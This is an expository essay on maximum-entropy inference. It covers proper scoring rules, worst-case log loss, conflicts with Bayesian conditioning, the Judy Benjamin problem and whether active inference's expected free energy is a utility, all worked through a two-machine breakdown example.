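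Grünwald and Dawid credit the game to the statistician I. J. Good, who described it in 1952. Its main attraction is that it rewards honest reports. *Entropy and Belief Networks* (2013) requires of a score that someone who believes P expect to do best by reporting P. A score with this property is called proper. Some plausible scores are not proper. Suppose a forecaster's reward were q(x), the probability she had announced for what happened. If she believed p*, she would expect an average reward of 0.465 for reporting it honestly, but 0.616 for claiming to be certain of two breakdowns.

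*Bayesian experimental design without posterior calculations* (2019) sets out how José Bernardo used proper scores in 1979 to treat experimental design as a decision problem. The experimenter chooses a design, observes the data, announces a distribution for the unknown quantity and is scored against the truth. With the log score, the value of an experiment is the information it is expected to provide. For someone who believes p*, an inspection that revealed only whether both machines would fail would reduce the expected log loss from 0.901 to 0.235 nats, so its value is 0.666 nats. *Generalizing Information to the Evolution of Rational Belief* (2019) describes Bernardo's distinction between the belief a scientist reports and the belief that inference justifies. Under a proper utility, the scientist has no reason to report a belief other than the justified one.

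This utility rewards accuracy about the number of breakdowns. Like the farmer's inference about the soil, it does not indicate which outcome is better. But once the forecaster has announced p*, she has a stake in the result, since her loss is 0.484 if both machines fail and 2.152 if neither does. If she could sabotage a machine, the score would give her a reason to do it. Grünwald and Dawid exclude this by assuming that Nature's choice does not depend on the announcement.

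### When the multiplier describes a goal

Since p*(x) is proportional to exp(0.834x), it is also the Boltzmann distribution for an agent with U(x) = x and β = 0.834. The multiplier is set by the known mean, so it doesn't show that the forecaster likes breakdowns. If the known mean were 0.5 instead of 1.5, p* would be (0.616, 0.268, 0.116) and the multiplier would be −0.834. A change in the records alone would then make the forecaster seem to dislike breakdowns.

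Grünwald and Dawid show that the multiplier is the slope of the maximum entropy as the required mean varies, apart from the sign convention. Economists would call it a shadow price. Raising the mean from 1.5 to 1.51 lowers the maximum entropy by about 0.008 nats, and the loss that the forecaster can guarantee falls by the same amount. At a mean of 1 the multiplier is zero, because equal probabilities already satisfy the constraint.

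The same algebra does describe a goal when the agent controls the distribution and the constrained quantity is its own utility. Suppose an agent chooses among three options with utilities 0, 1 and 2, and wants an average utility of 1.5 while keeping the entropy of its choice as high as possible. Its best policy is to choose them with probabilities 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616. The multiplier is now the agent's β. It equals 0.834, so a small increase in average utility reduces the entropy by 0.834 nats per unit of utility gained. Gottwald and Braun call this free energy from constraints.

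The two cases differ when the required average is low. An agent that wants an average utility of at least 0.5 can choose among the options at random, because that already gives it an average of 1, so it has no reason to move towards the worst option. A forecaster who learns that the mean is 0.5 has to shift her belief towards 0, because her distribution must have a mean of exactly 0.5.

### A bet on one breakdown

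Now suppose a bet wins 3 if exactly one machine breaks down and loses 1 otherwise, and utility is linear in these stakes. The expected gain is 4P(1) − 1, where P(1) is the probability of one breakdown, so the bet is worth taking if P(1) is above 0.25. Someone who adopts p* and then maximises expected utility accepts the bet, because its expected gain under p* is 0.07.

Someone who applies the worst-case rule directly to the bet refuses it. The constraint allows P(1) to be anything from 0 to 0.5, so the expected gain could be anything from −1 to +1, and refusing guarantees 0. She would also refuse the other side of the bet, because its expected gain is −1 if P(1) is 0.5.

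This is consistent with Grünwald and Dawid's theorem, because the bet has its own loss and therefore its own entropy. Someone who knows P does best to take the bet if P(1) is above 0.25 and refuse otherwise, so the generalised entropy is 1 − 4P(1) when P(1) is above 0.25 and 0 otherwise. Its maximum is 0, and every permitted distribution with P(1) at or below 0.25 reaches it. Any of these distributions suits this decision in the worst case, because it makes refusing reasonable, but p* is not one of them.

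*Inductive Inference and the Representation of Uncertainty* (2013) shows how to turn any decision into a score for beliefs, by giving each belief the payoff of the act that is best under it. For this bet, beliefs that put P(1) at 0.26 and 0.49 score the same, while a belief that puts it at 0.24 scores differently. The log score rewards every small improvement in a belief, but the bet's payoff depends only on which side of 0.25 the belief falls, so a guarantee about log loss gives no guarantee about the bet. *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through* (Grünwald, 2013) uses this kind of dependence on the game to formally distinguish different ways of applying a maximum-entropy distribution.

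The guarantee does hold when log loss measures what the decision-maker actually loses. Grünwald and Dawid name two such cases, coding and Kelly gambling, in which a gambler bets repeatedly to make her wealth grow as fast as possible. Suppose that each day she must divide all her money among the three possible numbers of breakdowns, and that a bookmaker pays three times the stake on the number that occurs. If she puts a share q(x) on each x, her wealth is multiplied by 3q(x), so the logarithm of her wealth grows by log 3 minus her log loss. Splitting her money according to p* gives an expected growth of 1.099 − 0.901, or about 0.197, under every permitted distribution. If the breakdowns average exactly 1.5 a day over some period, her wealth grows at a compound rate of about 22% a day over that period, whatever the order of the days. If she instead split her money according to (0, 0.5, 0.5),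 she would lose all of it on the first day without breakdowns.

### Is worst-case log loss a good reason for a belief?

Most people who form a belief aren't Kelly gamblers, so the game-theoretic argument needs another reason to use log loss. Grünwald and Dawid take no side. They expect the theorem to appeal to those who already accept worst-case reasoning, but they warn that minimax methods have their own problems and that maximum entropy can conflict with conditioning on evidence.

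In *Objective Bayesianism and the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2013), Jürgen Landes and Jon Williamson argue that degrees of belief should be probabilities, should fit the evidence about physical chances, and should otherwise be no more extreme than the evidence demands. Philosophers usually defend these norms separately. For example, they argue that someone whose degrees of belief aren't probabilities can be led to accept bets that lose whatever happens, and that someone whose beliefs don't fit the chances will lose in the long run. Landes and Williamson derive all three norms from the aim of minimising worst-case expected loss.

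Their case for log loss starts from ignorance of the stakes. When we decide how strongly to believe something, we seldom know which decisions the belief will guide, so we need a default loss. They propose four conditions for it:

- Fully believing a truth brings no loss.
- The less one believes a truth, the greater the loss.
- The loss from a truth depends only on how strongly one believes that truth.
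- If two propositions are independent according to one's beliefs, the loss when both are true is the sum of the separate losses.

Under the third condition, the loss is some function f(x) of the degree of belief x. The fourth then requires f(xy) = f(x) + f(y), since the degree of belief that two independent propositions are both true is the product of the degrees of belief in each. With the first two conditions, this leaves only f(x) = −k log x, for a positive constant k. The same equation produced the logarithm in Ortega and Braun's conversion theorem, but here it yields a penalty for mistaken belief, without implying that probable events are desirable.

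The third condition matters a lot because it excludes the Brier score. Suppose two machines break down and a forecaster had given that outcome a probability of 0.6. Her Brier loss is 0.24 if she divided the remaining 0.4 equally between the other two outcomes, but 0.32 if she put it all on one of them. Her log loss is 0.511 either way. Someone who thinks it matters how she divided the remaining probability would reject the condition, and would then have no reason to prefer p* to the Brier distribution. The expected gain from the bet is 0.33 under the Brier distribution and 0.07 under p*.

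When the bet is offered, the person learns the stakes, but all she knows about the true distribution is still that its mean is 1.5. If caution about that distribution was a good reason to adopt p*, it seems an equally good reason to refuse the bet. She accepts only because she now treats p* as if it were the true distribution. Landes and Williamson can reply that she formed her belief before the offer, when she didn't know the stakes. They would still need a reason for her to be cautious in forming beliefs but not in acting on them, and a default loss for unknown decisions doesn't provide one.

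Even with log loss, we have to decide which beliefs to score. The usual score covers only beliefs about the most specific possibilities, but a person also has beliefs about propositions such as "at least one machine will fail". Landes and Williamson allow different weights for different ways of dividing up the possibilities, and each choice of weights has its own entropy. If every proposition about X counts equally, the distribution that maximizes entropy for the workshop is (0.103, 0.294, 0.603), and the expected gain from the bet rises to 0.18.

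They favour standard entropy because it is language invariant. Adding a proposition we know nothing about, such as whether it will rain in another country, shouldn't alter our beliefs about the workshop. In one of their examples with four possibilities, counting every proposition equally gives one possibility a probability of 0.519, which falls to 0.502 when they add an unrelated proposition. They conjecture that standard entropy is the only invariant choice among the weightings they consider most suitable. They conclude only that a person may adopt any belief that is "sufficiently equivocal", partly because a most equivocal one may not exist. If all we know is that a coin lands tails more than half the time, no permitted probability is closest to one half.

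Language invariance does not cover every change of description. Suppose we distinguish which machine fails. There are then four possibilities instead of three, because one breakdown can happen in two ways. With the same mean of 1.5, the most entropic distribution makes each machine fail independently with probability 0.75. The probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 breakdowns are then (0.0625, 0.375, 0.5625), and the expected gain from the bet is 0.5. Unlike the rain, the new detail is related to the number of breakdowns, because if there are none the first machine can't have failed. P(1) has risen from 0.268 to 0.375, although we have learned nothing new about how often the machines fail. *Classical and Quantum Mechanics via Lie algebras* (2008) points out more generally that the result depends on which distribution we take to represent complete ignorance.

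That work also calls maximum entropy unreliable as a general-purpose tool, and considers it reliable only when the known averages belong to sufficient statistics of the true model, meaning summaries that capture everything the data reveal about the model's unknown parameters. *Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks* likewise argues that the need for the right constraints undermines the rule as a fundamental principle of inference. If the mean of 1.5 came from a log of 100 days, with one breakdown on 50 of them and two on the other 50, a forecaster who used only the mean would give a day without breakdowns a probability of 0.116, even though the log contains no such day. The worst-case guarantee still holds if the true mean is 1.5, but it protects her against distributions that the full log makes unlikely.

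## Does maximum entropy agree with Bayesian updating?

A Bayesian who learns that an event has happened updates by conditioning. She gives probability zero to every possibility that the event rules out and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Whether the maximum-entropy rule agrees with this depends on what she has learned. "The mean of X is 1.5" may be a report of an observation, such as 30 breakdowns in 20 days at the workshop, which is an event she can condition on. It may instead be a requirement that her probabilities for X have an expected value of 1.5. Such a requirement restricts what she believes, and it isn't obvious that it describes anything that happened.

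### Conditioning on an observed average

Suppose the workshop's days are independent, each is equally likely to have 0, 1 or 2 breakdowns, and she knows this. She then learns that the average over some number of days was 1.5, and wants to know how many breakdowns there were on the first day. If there were two days, the total was 3, so the first day had either 1 or 2 breakdowns with equal probability, which gives the distribution (0, 0.5, 0.5). If there were four days, the total was 6, and ten sequences have that total. The first day has no breakdowns in one of them, one breakdown in three and two breakdowns in six, which gives (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). For 20 days there are 8,533,660 sequences, and the distribution is (0.112, 0.276, 0.612). This is close to the maximum-entropy distribution for a mean of 1.5, which was p* = (0.116, 0.268, 0.616).

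In *Maximum Entropy and Conditional Probability* (1981), Van Campenhout and Cover proved a conditional limit theorem, which states that the first day's distribution converges to p* as the number of days grows. Vasicek had shown in *A Conditional Law of Large Numbers* (1980) that the frequencies in the whole series converge to the same distribution. In 1984, Imre Csiszár extended the conditional limit theorem to much more general kinds of evidence than averages.

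The proof compares two hypotheses about the workshop. If the chances are equal, every sequence of n days has probability (1/3)^n. If each day follows p* instead, a sequence with a total of S breakdowns has probability exp(αS)/Z^n, which depends only on S. Under either hypothesis, all sequences with the same total are equally likely, so conditioning on the total gives the same answer under both. Under p*, the expected number of breakdowns per day is 1.5, so when n is large, conditioning on an average of 1.5 leaves the distribution for the first day close to p*.

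The theorem requires a known baseline. Suppose she knew instead that each machine fails independently half the time, so that the baseline is (0.25, 0.5, 0.25). The limit is then (0.0625, 0.375, 0.5625), the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from that baseline among those with a mean of 1.5. Maximum entropy gave the same answer when we distinguished which machine had failed. The choice between the two descriptions looked arbitrary there, but here it depends on how often the machines actually fail.

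The possible values also matter. Van Campenhout and Cover give the example of draws that can only be 0, π or 5. If the average is exactly π, every draw must have been π, because no combination that includes a 0 or a 5 has that average. The average therefore determines the first draw, however many draws there were. This problem does not arise when the possible values are whole numbers.

Reports of an average are often less exact, and a related theorem by Oscar Lanford covers them. Suppose she learns only that the average lay between 1.5 and 1.8. The limit is still p* for a mean of 1.5, because nearly all the probability in that range falls on averages near 1.5. If the range includes 1, the baseline mean, she learns almost nothing about the first day.

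### One of the days, or the next day?

The theorem applies to a day included in the average. A forecaster usually wants to predict a day that isn't included, and the answer for that day can be very different. The table shows the results of conditioning on 30 breakdowns in 20 days, for three states of prior knowledge.

| What she assumed about the daily chances | One of the 20 days | The next day |
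|---|---|---|
| Equal chances of 0, 1 and 2 | (0.112, 0.276, 0.612) | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) |
| Each machine fails half the time, independently | (0.058, 0.385, 0.558) | (0.250, 0.500, 0.250) |
| Unknown, with every possible set of chances equally likely | (0.125, 0.250, 0.625) | (0.152, 0.261, 0.587) |

In the first two rows she already knew the chances, so she attributes the high average to luck and expects the next day to be like any other. In the third she learns about the chances themselves, and her forecast has a mean of 1.43. This is near the observed average but not equal to it, as a commenter on the LessWrong post *The Zen of Maxent as a Generalization of Bayes Updates* points out for Laplace's rule of succession, the two-outcome version of the third row.

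The first row is awkward for the maximum-entropy rule because the rule can give two forecasts from the same data, depending on whether we enter the average as an event or as a constraint. If we apply the rule to whole sequences of 21 days before seeing any data, it makes every sequence equally likely, and conditioning on the first 20 days leaves the forecast for the last day at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If we apply it directly to the last day with a required mean of 1.5, it gives p*.

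To get p* for the next day, one has to assume that the expected value equals the observed average. Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, calls this kind of assumption a constraint rule. He finds Jaynes's argument for the usual rule unsatisfactory and shows that other ways of turning data into constraints lead to very different probabilities. For example, someone might reasonably conclude from 20 days of data only that the mean is between 1.3 and 1.7. The distribution with the most entropy in that range is (0.195, 0.310, 0.495), which has a mean of 1.3. Uffink adds that whether maximum entropy conflicts with conditioning depends heavily on which constraint rule one uses.

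The difference matters to the Kelly gambler betting on the number of breakdowns. If she splits her money for the next day according to p*, and the chances are in fact equal, her wealth shrinks at a compound rate of about 20% a day. The worst-case guarantee of 22% growth applied only if the mean was 1.5 on the days she was betting on. She may suspect that the chances aren't equal. If they were, 20 days would total exactly 30 breakdowns only 0.24% of the time, against 10.8% for a total of 20, so an average this high is a good reason to revise a baseline she was unsure of. This is ordinary conditioning, and it requires prior probabilities for the alternatives.

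Physicists seldom face this problem. When they know the total energy of a gas and ask about one of its molecules, that molecule belongs to the group the total describes, which is the case the theorem covers. Van Campenhout and Cover use this to explain why maximum-entropy distributions are so common in physics. Physicists have identified the right quantities to average, and a gas contains a great many nearly independent molecules. The workshop's forecaster can't be sure that any of these conditions holds.

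### Learning an expected value

In 1971 Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony asked what happens if a Bayesian treats the stipulated mean as something that she might learn. Before she knows it, maximum entropy gives each value of X a probability of 1/3. When she learns that the mean is m, the probabilities take the proportions 1 : r : r², so

P(X = 1) = r/(1 + r + r²) = 1/(1 + r + 1/r).

Since r + 1/r is at least 2, and equals 2 only when r is 1, this probability is 1/3 when the mean is 1 and lower for every other mean. For example, it is 0.268 at a mean of 0.5 or 1.5.

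A Bayesian's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities she might have after learning the mean, weighted by how likely she thinks each mean is. Since none of those probabilities exceeds 1/3, their average can equal 1/3 only if all the weight is on the case where the probability is 1/3. She must therefore have been certain from the start that the mean was 1.

A Bayesian who is uncertain about the mean avoids this because learning certain means raises her probability of one breakdown. Suppose again that she considers every possible set of chances equally likely. Her initial probability of one breakdown is 1/3. It falls to 0.25 if she learns that the mean is 1.5, but rises to 0.5 if she learns that the mean is 1, because the sets of chances with that mean range from (0, 1, 0) to (0.5, 0, 0.5). Averaged over all possible means, her updated probability is exactly 1/3. Under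 maximum entropy, no mean raises the probability above 1/3, so nothing balances the decreases.

Friedman and Shimony's own example was a physical system with known energy levels. Their paper started a long exchange. Tribus and Motroni replied in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"* that the result showed consistency with Bayes' theorem. They argued that the background information already implies an expected energy, the plain average of the levels, so it is unsurprising that the Bayesian is certain of it. Friedman (1973) maintained in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes* that the difficulty verged on inconsistency. In *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities*, Shimony (1973) rejected a further defence by Arthur Hobson.

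Tribus and Motroni are right that someone who gives each value of X a probability of 1/3 should be certain that her own expected value is 1, since she can calculate it. But she need not be certain that it will still be 1 tomorrow. If the workshop's engineer is about to tell her the long-run mean, she can be quite unsure what he will say. Friedman and Shimony's argument applies to his report, but not to her knowledge of her present opinions.

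Jaynes answered in the late 1970s that a constraint is not an event. A statement about the mean of a probability distribution can restrict that distribution, but it doesn't describe anything that could happen to X, so one can't condition on it using Bayes' theorem. An observed frequency is an event, so one can condition on it but shouldn't use it as a constraint. This answer works when a modeller simply stipulates the constraint, for example to see what follows from setting the mean at 1.5. It is less convincing when a forecaster gets the number from a report or a record, since she could have assigned a probability to receiving it.

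In 1986 Teddy Seidenfeld found that the two methods agree when the prior is uniform and the constraints only give events probability 0 or 1, but not in general. He extended Friedman and Shimony's argument to Jaynes's treatment of repeated dice rolls, which uses the observed average as the expected value of a further roll. No Bayesian who thinks the order of the rolls is irrelevant can make all of these maximum-entropy predictions. The workshop example shows why. Suppose she will observe 20 days and then adopt the maximum-entropy distribution for whatever average she finds. Her probability of one breakdown on the next day will be 1/3 if the average is exactly 1 and lower otherwise, so her expected future probability is below her present one unless she is certain the average will be 1. Jaynes's answer doesn't help here, because the observed average is an event.

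In 1985 Brian Skyrms argued that maximum-entropy inference is a special case of conditioning. He moved the inference into a larger space of repeated trials, where the mean constraint becomes a fact about averages that one can condition on. The conditional limit theorem uses the same reasoning and has the same requirements, above all a baseline that the evidence can't change. Two years later he distinguished two uses of the rule. He thought it was inadequate for revising one's beliefs over time, but reasonable for supposing that a system's chances were different and asking what they would then be. The second use suits the workshop example, since "What would a typical day look like if the machines broke down more often?" asks about a supposed change, which doesn't need to have been assigned a probability.

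### Conditioning as the smallest change

Peter Williams had approached the relation from the other side. In 1980 he showed that conditioning is itself a case of minimising KL divergence. Suppose someone with prior p0 learns that event E has happened, so her new distribution q must give E probability 1. For any such q,

KL(q, p0) = KL(q, p0(·|E)) − log p0(E),

where p0(·|E) is the prior conditioned on E. The last term doesn't depend on q, so the minimum is at q = p0(·|E). If she begins with equal probabilities and learns that at least one machine failed, the smallest change takes her to (0, 0.5, 0.5), which is what conditioning gives.

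The method also handles uncertain evidence. If a noise from the workshop makes her 90% sure that at least one machine failed, minimising KL divergence gives (0.1, 0.45, 0.45). This update gives the event the required probability without changing the relative probabilities of the outcomes within the event or of those outside it. Philosophers call this Jeffrey's rule, after Richard Jeffrey.

*Entropy, Information, and the Updating of Probabilities* (Caticha, 2021) presents maximum entropy and Bayes' rule as special cases of one method, which can start from any prior and accept any constraint. Caticha arrives at this method by elimination. He requires it to apply to every problem, respect prior information and give a special place to independence, and argues that only KL divergence (he uses its negative, relative entropy) meets these requirements.

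Agreement with conditioning can't by itself justify using KL divergence for mean constraints, because other measures of distance agree with conditioning too. One is the squared Hellinger distance, Σ (√q(x) − √p0(x))². Minimising it after learning that E has happened also gives p0(·|E). But with a uniform baseline and a mean constrained to 1.5, it gives (0.128, 0.243, 0.628) instead of p*. The two distributions are close, but their probabilities of exactly one breakdown fall on either side of 0.25, above which the earlier bet was worth taking. Someone using KL divergence therefore accepts the bet and someone using Hellinger distance refuses it, although they would agree about every event they learned for certain. The case for KL has to rest on requirements like Caticha's.

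### The Judy Benjamin problem

In 1981 Bas van Fraassen described a case in which minimising KL divergence gives a result that many people find wrong. Private Judy Benjamin is lost on a military exercise. The ground is half Red territory and half Blue, and each half is divided into a headquarters area and a second-company area. She thinks she is equally likely to be in any of the four areas. An officer then tells her by radio that he doesn't know where she is, but that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in its headquarters area.

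| Distribution | Red headquarters | Red second company | All of Red | All of Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the message | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Smallest KL(q, p0) | 0.351 | 0.117 | 0.467 | 0.533 |
| Red kept at one half | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The probability of Red falls, even though the message seems irrelevant to whether she is in Red or Blue territory. Changing the odds within Red from 1:1 to 3:1 adds 0.131 nats times the new probability of Red to the divergence. Lowering that probability slightly from one half reduces this contribution, while the divergence from shifting the balance between Red and Blue is at first negligible. The divergence is therefore always smallest when the probability of Red is below one half, unless the reported odds are even. Odds of 1:3 would lower the probability of Red by the same amount. This is Friedman and Shimony's result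 again, with Blue in the place of one breakdown, except that the probability of Blue rises whichever uneven odds she hears.

Some decrease can be reasonable. If the odds were high enough to rule out the second-company area, conditioning would leave three equally likely areas and give Red a probability of 1/3. The KL answer moves smoothly from 1/2 to 1/3 as the odds rise from even to certainty. Even in the extreme case, the right answer depends on how the message came about. Suppose the officer knows where she is and has orders to rule out one Red area that she isn't in. If she is in Blue, he chooses between the two Red areas at random. He is then twice as likely to exclude the second-company area when she is in Red headquarters as when she is in Blue, and conditioning on his message leaves Red at 1/2.

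*Probability Update* (Grove and Halpern, 1997) takes this approach to the original problem and argues that ordinary conditioning can handle it, with answers that agree with intuition. Suppose the officer could have sent either of two messages, 3 to 1 for headquarters or 3 to 1 for the second company. Within Red territory he sends the right one three times in four, and in Blue he is equally likely to send either. Hearing the first message raises the probability of the Red headquarters area to 0.375, lowers that of the Red second-company area to 0.125, and leaves Red as a whole at one half. To reach 0.467 for Red by conditioning, Judy would have to think such a message about 14% more likely in Blue territory than in Red, and van Fraassen's story gives her no reason to think so.

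In *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem* (2011), Douven and Romeijn reach a similar answer without describing the officer's habits. They argue that Jeffrey's rule is enough. If Judy takes the message to give 0.375 to Red headquarters, 0.125 to the Red second-company area and 0.5 to Blue, the rule divides Blue evenly as before. The weakness is that she has to supply the 0.5 herself. Red also stays at one half if Judy minimises KL(p0, q) instead of KL(q, p0).

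*Entropy and Insufficient Reason* (Vasudevan, 2020) defends the maximum-entropy answer. On this analysis, Judy is being charitable to her informant by assuming that his report leaves out nothing relevant. This makes the decrease less odd, but it also makes the answer depend on an assumption about how informants behave. That assumption could be false of a particular officer, and Judy would want to use any evidence she had about him.

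### What it means for an agent who has to act

An agent who plans to update other than by conditioning can expect to undo her own decisions. Suppose the workshop's forecaster starts with equal probabilities and knows that the engineer will report a mean of either 0.5 or 1.5. She plans to adopt the maximum-entropy distribution for whichever mean he reports. A bookmaker sells her a ticket that pays $100 if exactly one machine fails. She gives that outcome a probability of 1/3, so she considers $33.33 a fair price. After the report, she values the ticket at $26.76 whichever mean she heard, and considers it fair to sell it back at that price. The two trades lose her $6.57 however many machines fail, and the bookmaker can arrange them without knowing more than she does.

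She would even pay not to hear the report. A bet that wins $7 if exactly one machine fails and loses $3 otherwise has an expected gain of $0.33 before the report but −$0.32 after either report, so she would then refuse it. By her present probabilities, listening to the engineer would make her give up a good bet. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this can't happen to an expected utility maximiser who updates by conditioning, because she never expects free information to make her decisions worse.

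She can restore consistency by changing her prior. If she considers the two reports equally likely and wants to adopt the maximum-entropy distribution after each, her prior must be the average of the two distributions, (0.366, 0.268, 0.366). She then values the ticket at $26.76 throughout and refuses the $7 bet from the start. But this prior isn't the distribution that the maximum-entropy rule gives someone with no information, and it depends on how likely she thinks each report is. If she gave a report of 1.5 a probability of 0.8, she would need (0.216, 0.268, 0.516). Alternatively, she can keep equal probabilities for the three outcomes and condition on the report, in which case at least one of the reports must leave the chance of one breakdown at 1/3 or higher. In both cases she relies on her prior for what the rule was meant to provide.

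These arguments have less force against someone who could not have anticipated the constraint. If the forecaster had never considered that anyone might tell her a mean, she had no plan for it that a bookmaker could have profited from. She can't condition on the report, because she has no prior for it, but she can use the rule to choose a new starting point. She can't claim that her earlier preferences required that choice.

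Some objective Bayesians accept that maximum entropy conflicts with conditioning and think conditioning is at fault. Jon Williamson, who with Landes defends maximum entropy on the basis of worst-case loss, holds that one should reapply the objective Bayesian norms to the total evidence each time it changes, whether or not the result agrees with conditioning. Metzger's *The "Red Faces" Problem for Bayesian Conditionalization* discusses a puzzle that Williamson published in March 2024 about a fair die whose faces are each red, blue or green. The puzzle challenges the idea that beliefs conditional on some evidence are simply conditional probabilities. Even if that challenge succeeds, someone who follows Williamson and knows which reports she might receive still faces the bookmaker's offer. She can decline to trade at her own fair prices, but then she no longer acts on those prices as expected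 utility theory assumes.

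## Is the expected free energy of active inference a utility?

Active inference, Karl Friston's account of how organisms perceive and act, uses a preferred distribution in place of a separate utility function. This distribution assigns probabilities to what the agent might observe, and the more probable it makes an observation, the more the agent prefers it. For someone who likes warmth, the distribution gives feeling warm a high probability. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025) defines value as the log probability of preferred outcomes.

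The agent also has a model of how its actions change the hidden state of the world and what it would observe in each state. It uses the model to predict the results of each policy, which in this literature usually means a fixed sequence of actions. It gives each policy a score G, its expected free energy, where lower is better. In *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (van Oostrum, Langer and Ay, 2024), the agent then picks a policy at random, with probability proportional to exp(−G).

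### Two ways of writing the score

Let C(o) be the preferred probability of an observation o. For a given policy, let q(o) be the predicted probability of o, and q(s) the predicted probability of the hidden state s. For a single step,

G = −E[log C(o)] − E[KL(q(s|o), q(s))].

The first average is the expected log preference. The second is the information gain, which measures how far, on average, the observation will move the agent's beliefs about the state. A policy scores well if it leads to preferred observations or to informative ones.

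The same number can be written as

G = KL(q(o), C(o)) + E[H(o|s)].

The first term, risk, is the divergence between predicted and preferred observations. The second, ambiguity, is the uncertainty about the observation that would remain if the agent knew the state.

The two forms agree because the entropy of the observations, H(q), cancels. The negative expected log preference is a cross-entropy, so it equals H(q) plus the risk. The information gain equals H(q) minus the ambiguity, because the uncertainty about o that isn't noise comes from uncertainty about s. Subtracting the information gain from the cross-entropy leaves risk plus ambiguity.

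The expected log preference is an expected utility with U(o) = log C(o), because C stays fixed while the policy varies. Van Oostrum and colleagues call this term "utility". The whole score is a different matter. Rearranging the terms gives

−G = E[log C(o)] + H(q) − E[H(o|s)],

which is J with U = log C and β = 1, minus the ambiguity. If the state always determines the observation, there is no ambiguity and −G is simply J. If the agent already knows what the state will be, there is no information to gain and −G is the expected utility. Between these extremes the score rewards some of the randomness in what the agent will see and not the rest.

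### The same lottery with different scores

Suppose an agent's preferred distribution gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2. The agent can take A from an open tray. It can open a sealed box, which somebody packed earlier with A (80% likely) or B (20%). Or it can use a machine that it understands completely and that delivers A or B at random with the same odds.

| Policy | Expected log preference | Information gain | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
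|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tray | −0.223 | 0 | 0.223 | 0 | 0.223 |
| Box | −0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Machine | −0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

An expected utility maximiser with U = log C chooses the tray and is indifferent between the box and the machine. Expected free energy ranks the box first, the tray second and the machine last. The box and the machine offer the same lottery over A and B, so no function of that lottery, linear or not, can reproduce this ranking.

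G still isn't an expected utility when the description of the outcome includes the hidden state. A box that certainly contains A has a G of 0.223, and one that certainly contains B has a G of 1.609. If G were the average of fixed numbers attached to pairs of states and observations, the uncertain box's G would fall between these two values, but it is 0.

The ranking also depends on how the modeller describes the machine. Suppose a spinning wheel inside it determines the result. If the modeller treats the wheel's final position as a hidden state, then seeing A or B reveals that position. The machine's ambiguity drops to zero, its information gain rises to 0.500, and it ranks equal to the box, although neither the machine nor the agent's experience of it has changed. Under expected utility theory, the ranking is the same for both descriptions, provided the agent cares only about A and B.

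A preferred distribution C therefore contains more than a ranking of lotteries. A modeller can build it from a utility function by making C(o) proportional to exp(αU(o)). If the score were only the expected log preference, every positive α would represent the same preferences. When the score also includes information gain, α determines how much utility the agent will give up for a nat of information. With U(A) = 1 and U(B) = 0, the tray has 0.2α more expected log preference than the box, and the box has 0.500 nats more information gain. The agent therefore chooses the tray if α is above 2.5, which corresponds to a preferred probability for A above 92.4%. The modeller has to set this trade-off when choosing C, but choices between ordinary lotteries provide no evidence about it.

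### Information as a means and as an end

In Bayesian decision theory, information about the world is worth the improvement it brings to later decisions. Suppose a prize is behind the left door with probability 0.8 and otherwise behind the right one. A clue that is correct 90% of the time raises the chance of winning from 80% to 90%, so it is worth a tenth of the prize. A clue that is correct 70% of the time is worth nothing. Even if it points to the door on the right, the prize is still 63% likely to be behind the left one, so the player chooses the left door either way. The second clue still has an information gain of 0.053 nats, and all of it counts as a benefit in the expected free energy.

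Van Oostrum and colleagues illustrate their mathematics with a T-shaped maze, a standard example in this field. One arm has a reward and the other a loss, and either arm is equally likely to have the reward. A cue elsewhere in the maze shows which arm has it. An agent that enters an arm has to stay there. The reward arm gives a reward, and the other arm a loss, 98% of the time. The preferred probabilities of a reward, a loss and neither are in the ratio 3:1:2. For an agent in the centre with one move left, the terms are as follows, omitting a constant shared by all moves.

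| Last move | Expected log preference | Information gain | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the centre | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Visit the cue | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| Enter an arm without knowing | 0.549 | 0.595 | 1.144 |

It is too late to use the cue, so an agent that maximised expected log preference would be indifferent between visiting it and staying put. An agent that minimised expected free energy would prefer to visit the cue. It would even prefer choosing an arm blindly to staying put, because finding out where the reward was outweighs the risk of a loss.

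With two moves left, the information is useful as well. An agent that visits the cue and then enters the correct arm has an expected log preference of 1.770 over the two moves, against 1.386 if it stays out of the arms. A Bayesian with the same utilities would therefore visit the cue too. Watching an agent seek information before it acts doesn't tell us whether it values information for its own sake, because the two accounts predict different behavior only when the agent can't use what it learns.

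Friston and colleagues argue that expected free energy leads to Bayes-optimal behaviour in a "dual sense", since it covers both Bayesian decision theory and the optimal design of experiments. As in Bernardo's account, information gain is the right score for an experiment when the experimenter's beliefs will later be graded by the log score. But the experimenter's options all concern the same unknown quantity, whereas an agent in active inference can change the hidden state, so its information gain depends on how uncertain it was beforehand as well as on how much it finally knows. The agent ends up equally sure of what it has whether it chooses the tray or the box, and the box earns an extra 0.500 only because its contents were uncertain at first. A log score for final beliefs would rate the two equally, so the agent would choose the tray, which has the higher expected log preference.

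### When active inference maximises reward

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, work out when active inference and reward maximisation lead to the same actions. They start with an agent that sees the state directly and knows both the effects of its actions and the reward of each state. Expected free energy is then the KL divergence from the predicted distribution over courses of events to the preferred distribution. The agent maximises reward if its preferred distribution spreads all its probability equally over the courses of events with the highest reward.

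One can approach such a distribution by letting α grow without limit. Differences in expected log preference grow with α, while the information gain from an observation with n possible values is at most log n. Utility therefore eventually outweighs any information that is valuable only for its own sake, and such information can only break ties. Since the information gain term is what distinguishes active inference from reward maximisation, the two agree in this limit.

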